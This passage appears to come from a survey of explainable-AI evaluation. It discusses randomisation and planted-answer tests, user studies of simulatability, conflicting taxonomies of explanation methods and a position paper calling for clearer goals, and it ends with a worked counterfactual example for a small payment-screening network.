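Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised two further problems in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. First, pure noise gets an excellent score, because two unrelated noisy pictures are never similar. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot use it, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. In networks with connections that skip layers, even the outputs stayed similar after Binder and colleagues randomised one layer.

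These problems help explain why the tests disagree. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradients when Binder and colleagues randomised the network, but clearly better when they covered parts of the picture. Binder helped invent LRP and so has a stake in the dispute, but that doesn't affect the argument about noise, which is mathematical.

These critics object to using the tests to rank methods or reject them outright, but they don't dispute that an explanation should depend on the model. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) similarly concludes that failing a test on one network and task doesn't prove that a method generally ignores the weights.

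Randomisation is still a standard check. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it as a test of fidelity, and Heap and colleagues applied it to sparse autoencoders. The reporting checklist by Sarpong and Commey calls for at least one randomisation test and one measure of faithfulness or stability from each group. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomised ten layers and scored each method by one minus the absolute correlation between the heatmaps from before and after. Pure noise would score close to the maximum, so a high score shows only that the heatmap changed.

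### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building a dataset in which only one feature can predict the label. They train a network on it until the network is accurate, then check whether the explanation marks that feature. Shrikumar and colleagues did this with patterns in artificial DNA, and Yu and colleagues with invented facts.

Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of handwritten digits. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, each to 99% accuracy. Gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In another task, each picture contained two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label always came from a fixed group of classes that included espresso but not baboon. Both methods highlighted the espresso.

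This supports guided backpropagation more strongly than the randomisation tests count against it, because the correct heatmap is known in advance. But although the planted feature determines the label, the network may still use other features. In the task with two photographs, the network was only 77% accurate. It might also have learned to recognise baboons in order to ignore them, in which case a faithful heatmap should highlight the baboon too.

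Researchers can also use a planted answer to check only the part of an explanation it covers. If they add an unused input x3 to the small network, they can reject any explanation that gives x3 credit. But they can't use this test to choose between crediting x1 and x2 with (1/3, 2/3) or (1/2, 1/2), because both inputs affect the output and the two methods define contribution differently.

### What people can do with explanations

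Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. They collected more than 2,100 predictions about two models from 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to classify people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

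In the forward test, students first saw 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations, and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predicted what the model would do with an edited version of the input. The model got half the cases wrong, so students couldn't succeed just by giving the right answer. The explained examples were separate from the forward test cases because an explanation such as LIME's often gives away the output.

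Before seeing explanations, students were right 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for the personal records. Accuracy was clearly higher with explanations in only two cases. It rose by 11 percentage points with LIME on the personal records, and by nearly 10 points with prototype-based explanations in the counterfactual test. Either gain could be a false positive, because Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons and could expect about one at the usual 5% threshold. Students also saw the examples twice, so practice may have helped them.

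The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped in the counterfactual test. Students gave some of their highest ratings to an approach that combined four methods, but it didn't clearly improve their predictions. Plausibility ratings are therefore a poor substitute for simulatability tests, at least for these methods and students.

Jesus and colleagues (2021) ran a study with fraud analysts, which is closer to the application-grounded level. According to Ras and colleagues, the analysts decided significantly faster with explanations from methods such as LIME and SHAP than with the data alone. They were also slightly less accurate, though this difference was not statistically significant. Measuring both speed and accuracy is useful because a company with a long queue of suspicious payments might value the time saved, but faster decisions could also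 be careless.

Studies with people are expensive, so some researchers now use models in place of the participants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model to predict the outputs of the model being explained from its explanations, and uses the second model's success to estimate how useful the explanations would be to people. This estimate relies on earlier findings that simulatability correlates with people's evaluations of usefulness. Hase and Bansal's results with students give reason to doubt that this correlation holds in general.

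Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found another reason for doubt. They gave language models explanations of how a text classifier works and had them predict its labels for new texts. As in Hase and Bansal's study, the classifier was wrong on half the test cases, so a language model that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Yet language models given only the names of the labels, without explanations or examples, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To do so, they must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, perhaps because the same texts are hard for both.

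Explanations added little when language models could easily guess the label. For a task that involved telling dentists from doctors, one method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it. Both led to the same average score of 0.712. Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the label was harder for the models to guess.

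Replacing the label names with "Class_0" and "Class_1" prevents such guessing but creates another shortcut. Poché and colleagues invented a useless explanation that merely names the predicted class, such as "surgeon" for a text the classifier labels "surgeon". It beat every real concept-based method because it revealed what "Class_0" stood for. They recommend including an explanation of this kind in every such test, to show how much of a score comes from leaked labels, and testing more of the classifier's mistakes. This experiment can't show whether people would take the same shortcuts.

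A high automated faithfulness score also doesn't establish that an explanation is useful. Oliva and Lago-Fernández report that explanations with higher scores agreed better with lists of emotional words and with regions that people had marked in photographs. This links the scores to plausibility, but not to usefulness, since nobody used the explanations. It isn't clear that the link is desirable. If a network recognises gulls from the sea in the background, a faithful heatmap should highlight the sea, even if people marked the bird. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen did compare automated heatmap scores with how well people judged image labels, and found a poor correlation.

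### Whether a test needs a definition first

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers can't validate an explanation until they have defined what it is supposed to explain, and to whom. Each test compares the explanation with something different: deletion with the effect of removing features, randomisation with the explanation of a damaged network, and ROAR with the performance of new networks. A method can therefore pass one test and fail another, and neither result shows whether it is faithful in general. For example, Integrated Gradients did no better than random selection in ROAR but came out best in Oliva and Lago-Fernández's deletion test. Without a definition, a researcher could run several tests and report only the most flattering result.

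Doshi-Velez and Kim's first level suggests that we can evaluate an explanation without agreeing on what an explanation is. For example, an explanation is useful if doctors make better diagnoses with it than without it. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with wolves and huskies, LIME helped people notice that the classifier relied on snow, whether or not one accepts LIME's definition of importance. An engineer can also confirm the fault by removing the snow from the images and running the classifier again.

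The reply doesn't fully remove the need for a definition, because someone has to choose the task and decide what counts as success. The example of the fraud analysts shows how much depends on that choice. A method that succeeds at one task may also not succeed at another. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a heatmap that correctly highlights a lesion on a mammogram. The heatmap would do well in a test of finding lesions, but it would tell a radiologist who had already found the lesion nothing about the diagnosis or what to do next.

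Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore propose combining the two approaches. Researchers would define a property such as stability, hypothesize that it is useful for a particular task, and test that hypothesis with people before relying on an automated score. This would be slow, and only 11% of the explainability papers they surveyed included any user study, but it would show which automated scores can be trusted for which tasks.

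Some purposes require a faithful explanation even when an unfaithful one would score better. A bank could judge its explanations by how many rejected applicants accept the decision without complaint, and a soothing but false reason might score highest. But applicants who want to contest the decision need the real reason, so someone also has to compare the explanation with what the model did.

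## Why newcomers struggle to map the field

People choosing an explanation method and a test for it usually look for an overview first. Speith's *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (2022) describes the surge in publications as an "almost insurmountable wall" for anyone trying to enter the field or keep up with it. Taxonomies, which sort methods into categories, should make this easier, but Speith counted six new ones from 2021 alone and argues that their differences may confuse newcomers further.

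Ras and colleagues call entering the field "a daunting task". They suggest that explanations vary so much partly because researchers tend to produce whatever fits their own idea of an explanation.

### Four ways to sort the same methods

Speith compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that contain or discuss taxonomies. This was not a systematic search, but the papers include some of the best-known surveys. Their authors sort methods in four ways:

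- By functioning, which is how a method gets information out of a model. It might alter the input, for example, or use the model's gradients. This suits people who want to develop new methods.
- By result, such as feature scores, a surrogate or a set of examples. This suits people who are choosing a method for a product and already know what its users need.
- By conceptual dimensions, such as stage, scope and access. This suits people who want an overview of the whole field. Authors can add dimensions as they like, and Sokol and Flach list more than 30.
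- By a mixture of these. Authors first divide methods by stage and access, then into explanations by simplification, explanations by feature relevance, visual explanations and local explanations.

Speith recommends the mixed approach for newcomers because it combines the most important distinctions and the papers that use it cover many methods. But Speith also warns that the approach's diagrams are "highly misleading". They show the last four groups side by side, as if a method could belong to only one, although LIME fits all four. This warning seems more important than the recommendation, because a beginner can learn the names of methods from a long list but will misunderstand how they are related if they trust the diagrams. The field guide's three families carry a similar risk, because they also overlap.

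### One method under several labels

Some category names are misleading. "Explanation by simplification" usually means training a surrogate model, but a newcomer could easily think it means simplifying the network. Many authors call models that people can understand "transparent", although a deep network with published weights is also transparent in the ordinary sense.

Authors also disagree about which categories matter. Angelov and colleagues include a category for "human-centric methods", Arrieta and colleagues include one for textual explanations, and Samek and Müller include one for meta-explanations, which combine the results of other explanation methods. Speith expected taxonomies with different purposes to differ in detail, but not in their main categories.

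The same method can therefore end up in very different categories. The table shows how Angelov and colleagues, Belle and Papantonis, McDermid and colleagues, and Samek and Müller classify five methods. A dash means that Speith found no classification.

| Method | Angelov | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid | Samek and Müller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Surrogate model | Simplification | Feature importance, by perturbation | Surrogate |
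| TCAV | Concept model | - | - | Meta-explanation |
| Counterfactuals | - | Local explanation | Example-based | - |
| DeepLIFT | - | Feature relevance | Feature importance, by perturbation | Uses the model's structure |
| Integrated Gradients | - | Feature relevance | Feature importance, by gradients | Local perturbation |

The labels "surrogate", "simplification" and "feature importance" are all correct for LIME. The first two mean the same thing, and the third describes what the user reads from the surrogate. But a beginner who doesn't know this might think the labels refer to different methods. The labels for counterfactuals are compatible too, because "local" refers to their scope and "example-based" to their form.

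TCAV's labels are harder to reconcile. "Concept model" suggests a network built around concepts, such as a concept bottleneck, but TCAV tests an ordinary network after training. "Meta-explanation" may refer to how TCAV combines sensitivities from many images into one score.

The two most detailed classifications disagree about DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. McDermid and colleagues say that DeepLIFT works by perturbation and Integrated Gradients does not, while Samek and Müller say the opposite. Ras and colleagues put both under backpropagation. Both methods compare the input with a baseline, which resembles perturbation, and pass information backwards through the network, which uses its structure, so it is a mistake to make people choose one label. At (1,1) in the small network `f = 1 - ReLU(1 - x1 - 2*x2)`, both methods give the same scores, which would surprise anyone who learned from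 either taxonomy that they are opposites.

### A survey of surveys

Newcomers also have to choose among overviews of the field. For *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel scanned the first 300 results of each Google Scholar search and followed references to further reviews. They examined more than 70 surveys published between 2010 and early 2021, most from the last three of those years, and described more than 50. They concluded that the literature on how to structure the field had itself become "overwhelming" for beginners and practitioners.

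To help readers choose, Schwalbe and Finzel labelled the surveys by length, level of detail and audience. They marked about half of the 18 broad surveys of methods, including the field guide, as suitable for beginners, so a beginner still has about nine to choose from. The labels reflect the surveys' stated aims or Schwalbe and Finzel's judgement, not readers' experience.

They then merged the surveys' terms into a single taxonomy with three main parts: the problem, the method that explains it, and the metrics for judging the result. They used it to classify more than 50 methods, but even their own labels don't always match between the text and the table. The text describes partial dependence plots, which show a feature's average effect across a dataset, as global, and ICE plots as the local equivalent. But the table marks ICE plots as global and leaves partial dependence plots unmarked.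 The table also lists TCAV under feature importance, whereas the text uses TCAV's concept vectors as an example of prototypes.

Synonyms are a smaller problem than words with two meanings, because a double meaning is harder to notice. Schwalbe and Finzel found that researchers use "faithfulness", "fidelity", "soundness" and "causality" for much the same property, and a reader can learn this from a glossary.

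| Word | Meaning for a particular method | Meaning in Schwalbe and Finzel's list of metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Integrated Gradients: the scores add up to the change in output | The explanation is accurate for a wide range of inputs |
| Consistency | SHAP: a feature's score doesn't fall when it contributes more | Models that compute the same function get the same explanation |
| Sensitivity | Integrated Gradients: a feature that changes the output on its own gets a non-zero score | The explanation changes when the output changes a lot |

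Integrated Gradients is consistent in the sense used in the list of metrics but not in SHAP's sense. A newcomer who reads in one paper that it "satisfies consistency" and in another that it "violates consistency" may think one of the papers is wrong.

### What researchers publish

Moshkovitz and colleagues looked for the causes of this confusion in the research itself. Their position paper, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, combines a survey of papers with a survey of people. For the first, they used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from the conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

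| What the authors claim to do | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Propose a new method as the main contribution | 77% |
| Test faithfulness | 56% |
| Work mainly on theory | 20% |
| Propose a new evaluation metric | 17% |
| Define interpretability or explainability formally | 11% |
| Run a user study | 11% |

For every paper with a formal definition, seven mainly proposed a new method. Many of the theoretical papers dealt with questions that Moshkovitz and colleagues consider peripheral to explainability. These proportions varied little between conferences. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe the papers as coming from 2023 and 2024, although their results also include ICLR 2025.

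The figures depend on how well the language model read the papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of its roughly 12,000 answers, about one per question, and agreed with 22 (88%). With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%. Errors matter most for the rare answers. If the model wrongly found a formal definition in one out of ten papers, those mistakes alone would produce nearly all of the 11%. Mistakes on that scale could not produce the 77%, so the finding that most papers propose new methods is much more reliable.

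The sample also doesn't match the argument very well. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticise post-hoc methods that researchers promote as useful to people, but exempt work on a network's internals that aims at scientific understanding. Yet about half of the sampled papers were mainly about models that are interpretable by design, and 19% were about mechanistic interpretability. There was also no comparison with other machine learning papers, and 77% may not be unusual because conferences of this kind generally reward new methods.

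User studies were more common outside the main machine learning conferences. In a smaller check of papers from 2025, they appeared in 19% of those at the computer vision conference CVPR and 20% of those at the language conference ACL. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that user studies are also more common at human-computer interaction conferences, which they did not include. A newcomer who reads only the main machine learning conferences will miss much of the research on whether explanations help people.

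### What users of the methods report

For their other survey, Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Between them, the 34 people named 40 methods. They could report several difficulties:

| Difficulty | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know how to check the quality of an explanation | 15 | 44.1% |
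| Found it hard to understand the results or explain them to users | 15 | 44.1% |
| Had trouble fitting the method into their work | 13 | 38.2% |
| Lacked computing power or data | 10 | 29.4% |
| Found it unclear how to set the method's parameters | 9 | 26.5% |
| Did not know which method to choose | 8 | 23.5% |

Thus, more people had trouble judging explanations than choosing a method. Five people assumed their explanations were correct without testing them because the explanations matched their expectations, treating plausibility as evidence of faithfulness. Three more ran no test and were unsure whether their explanations were correct.

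Even so, 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. They also warn that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

We can learn little about newcomers from these answers. Only nine of the 34 respondents had between one and three years of experience in machine learning, and the results are not broken down by experience. Twenty-four worked at universities and six in industry. Moshkovitz and colleagues left out nine other respondents who used only interpretable models, because they had not had to check a post-hoc explanation. Even if the 34 were a random sample, the true share of people who don't know which method to choose could be between about 12% and 40%.

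### Which causes the evidence supports

There are at least five possible reasons why the field is hard to enter, and the evidence for them differs.

The evidence is most direct for free parameters, settings that the user has to choose without knowing what they mean for the explanation. In LIME, one such setting is the width of the neighbourhood, and calculation confirms that it strongly affects the small network's scores at (1,1). Nine people in the survey also said it was unclear how to set parameters. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders have the same problem, because nobody has formally explained how the chosen level of sparsity affects what the latents mean.

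Inconsistencies in vocabulary are also well documented, including the conflicting labels for DeepLIFT and the two meanings of "consistency". But their effect on readers is an inference. Speith writes that such differences "may" confuse people but did not test whether they do.

Research on input features, training examples and internal components is also separated, as Zhang, Han and colleagues describe. A newcomer may therefore learn the same idea three times without noticing. But a small, separate literature may help someone who only wants to find mislabelled training data, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

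The volume of explainability research may make the field hard to enter mainly because researchers can't agree on how to eliminate methods. Beginners in any popular part of machine learning face thousands of papers, but most don't have to read them all because they can use a standard benchmark to see which methods work best. In explainability, each new method joins the list of candidates, and researchers rarely rule any out.

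That would make unstated goals the underlying cause, as Moshkovitz and colleagues believe. Their evidence is suggestive but indirect. The low share of formal definitions doesn't prove that authors leave their goals unstated, since a goal can be stated clearly in ordinary words. Moshkovitz and colleagues agree that a problem statement need not be purely mathematical. The 15 people who could not check an explanation's quality may have lacked a clear goal, but they may also have lacked time, data or training.

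### The case for foundations first

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field has reversed the natural order of research by developing methods before deciding what they should achieve. Results then don't accumulate. If one team's heatmap is meant to show sensitivity and another's contribution, but neither team says so, comparing the two can't settle anything. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to prioritize defining what an explanation is for, specifying the properties it needs, testing it on a real task, and working out how people can act on it. They are not asking researchers to pause developing methods.

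Moshkovitz and colleagues consider three opposing views. One is that the field is too immature for foundations because many existing methods are broken or misleading, and that it would be better to discard these methods than to build theories around them. They reply that foundations need not consist of theorems about existing methods, and could instead be goals and evaluation standards that future methods have to meet.

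Another view is that new methods bring quicker benefits. A company with a faulty model needs help now, and a method without rigorous support may still reveal the fault. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that such speed is often desirable in applied work, but they call it shortsighted to neglect the long term, since good principles could lead to larger advances and prevent wasted effort. This is a prediction, and their own survey partly supports the opposing view, because most respondents found existing methods helpful.

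Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability lacks the clear signal of progress that deep learning had. Deep learning engineers found successful designs long before anyone could explain their success, but they could see when a new network made fewer mistakes on the same test. Others expect agreement on explainability to emerge from the methods in the same way. Without a comparable signal, more methods are likely to add to the confusion.

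This is their strongest reply, but it supports better tests directly and formal definitions only indirectly. Integrated Gradients came with precise axioms in 2017, yet Bilodeau and colleagues later proved that scores with these properties can be useless for predicting how the output will respond to a change. Planted-answer tests, by contrast, have given clear signals in narrow areas, such as in Yu and colleagues' work on data attribution. Some foundations also came from studying existing methods. Krishna and colleagues could not have described the disagreement problem with only one method to study. So it seems best to develop goals, tests and methods together, and to expect a paper about a new method to state the question the method answers.

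Moshkovitz and colleagues add that conference reviewers would have to count a well-defined problem or a careful evaluation as a contribution in its own right. Otherwise, researchers who follow the advice may find their work harder to publish than a paper proposing another new method. That seems likely, but their survey did not examine how reviewers decide.

### Remedies on offer

The field guide's lookup tables are the most practical aid for someone who already has a network. Someone who classifies images with a convolutional network, for example, will find many matching rows, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. The tables don't help them choose between these methods, because there is no column for the question the user wants to answer. There is also no row for general counterfactual methods. The closest entry is representation erasure, which can search for the fewest words to delete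 from a text to change a classifier's decision. It is listed under visualisation, where someone looking for a counterfactual might never find it.

Speith proposes three aids to be used together, one of which is a taxonomy that treats functioning, result and output format as separate dimensions alongside stage, scope and access. A method can have more than one value in a dimension, so LIME can be both a surrogate and a source of feature scores. Giving DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both labels would solve the problem with them too. The taxonomy works less well for counterfactuals, which Speith places under feature relevance together with TCAV. A counterfactual is a changed input, not a set of relevance scores, so this placement adds another debatable label.

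The second aid is a database that users could search for a particular kind of method, such as those that display feature relevance as a picture. Someone would have to classify hundreds of new methods a year and settle disagreements about the labels. The third is a decision tree that begins with a practical question, such as whether the system already exists. Different professions could have their own trees, and one method could appear at the end of several branches. Arya and colleagues at IBM had already built a toolbox of eight methods around a similar tree. A tree is the most promising of the three aids for beginners because they can use it without knowing the field's vocabulary.

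Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a checklist for papers about explanation methods. It comes down to five questions:

1. Do the authors define precisely what the explanation is for and who will use it?
2. Could an experiment prove their main claim wrong?
3. Do they test faithfulness in a way that fits their stated aim?
4. Do they describe a concrete use, and not just a vague benefit such as "trust"?
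5. Do they test the method with its intended users, or with a substitute that earlier studies have validated?

Research on counterfactuals does well on the first question because it looks for the smallest feasible change that would alter a prediction. Papers that offer "human-understandable concepts" often do badly because they never define what a concept is. Moshkovitz and colleagues admit that perhaps no paper meets all five standards. They wrote the checklist to guide research, but a newcomer could also use it to decide which papers to read closely. It won't show which of two good methods suits a particular problem.

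Unified frameworks reduce how much a beginner has to learn. Someone who understands removal, gradients and linear approximation for input features can use the scheme of Zhang, Han and colleagues to see where the same techniques reappear for training examples and internal components. *GFGE* instead describes how an explanation is produced. It divides the work into interpreting the data, the model and the output; running an optional post-hoc analysis; and combining the results. It also records the evidence behind each claim, which could help an auditor trace a sentence such as "your income was too low" to its source. *GFGE* is less useful for choosing a method, since the user must already have one to describe.

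None of these works reports a test with newcomers. Schwalbe and Finzel showed that their taxonomy can accommodate more than 50 methods, and *GFGE* applied the framework to several families of methods and three difficult cases. These exercises show that an expert can use a scheme to describe methods, but not that a beginner can use it to choose one. A suitable experiment would give beginners realistic problems, let half of the participants use the scheme, and compare the two groups' choices. Each problem would need to include a precise question so that the researchers could tell which choices were good.

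### From a question to a method and a check

A beginner can also start from a precise question without any of these aids. Suppose a bank uses the small network to decide which suspicious payments to hold. The inputs are two warnings, where x1 is 1 if the payment comes from a new device and x2 is 1 if it goes to a new account. An output of 1 means that the bank holds the payment. One customer's payment triggers both warnings, so its input is (1,1). A clerk wants to know which warnings would have to be cleared for the bank to release it.

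1. Write down the question, the contrast and the possible changes. Here the question is "Which warnings would have to be off for the network to release this payment instead of holding it?" A warning is either on or off, so values such as 0.5 don't count.
2. Rule out methods that answer a different question. The gradient describes slight changes, which are impossible here. Integrated Gradients gives (1/3, 2/3), but these scores depend on values between 0 and 1. The Shapley value gives (1/2, 1/2), which might lead the clerk to think that clearing one warning would get the customer halfway. Data attribution would return old payments from the training data.
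3. Choose a method that answers the question directly. A counterfactual search looks for the smallest set of warnings to switch off. It needs only the network's outputs, so it would work even if the bank had bought the network from a company that kept the weights secret.
4. Run the search. Switching off either warning alone leaves the output at 1, and switching off both brings it down to 0. The clerk's answer is "both".
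5. Check the answer against the network. The runs on (0,1), (1,0) and (0,0) prove that the change works and that no smaller one does.
6. Check that people understand it. The bank could show clerks other held payments and ask them to predict whether clearing a particular warning would release each one. If clerks who have seen explanations predict no better than those who haven't, the explanations are correct but unhelpful.

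In a real system, 30 warnings might be on at once, which makes more than a billion combinations. The bank can't test them all, but it can test every set of one, two or three warnings in 4,525 runs. If it tests single warnings first, then pairs, then triples, the first set that releases the payment will be one of the smallest that can. If none of the sets works, the clerk can tell the customer that clearing three or fewer warnings would not release the payment.
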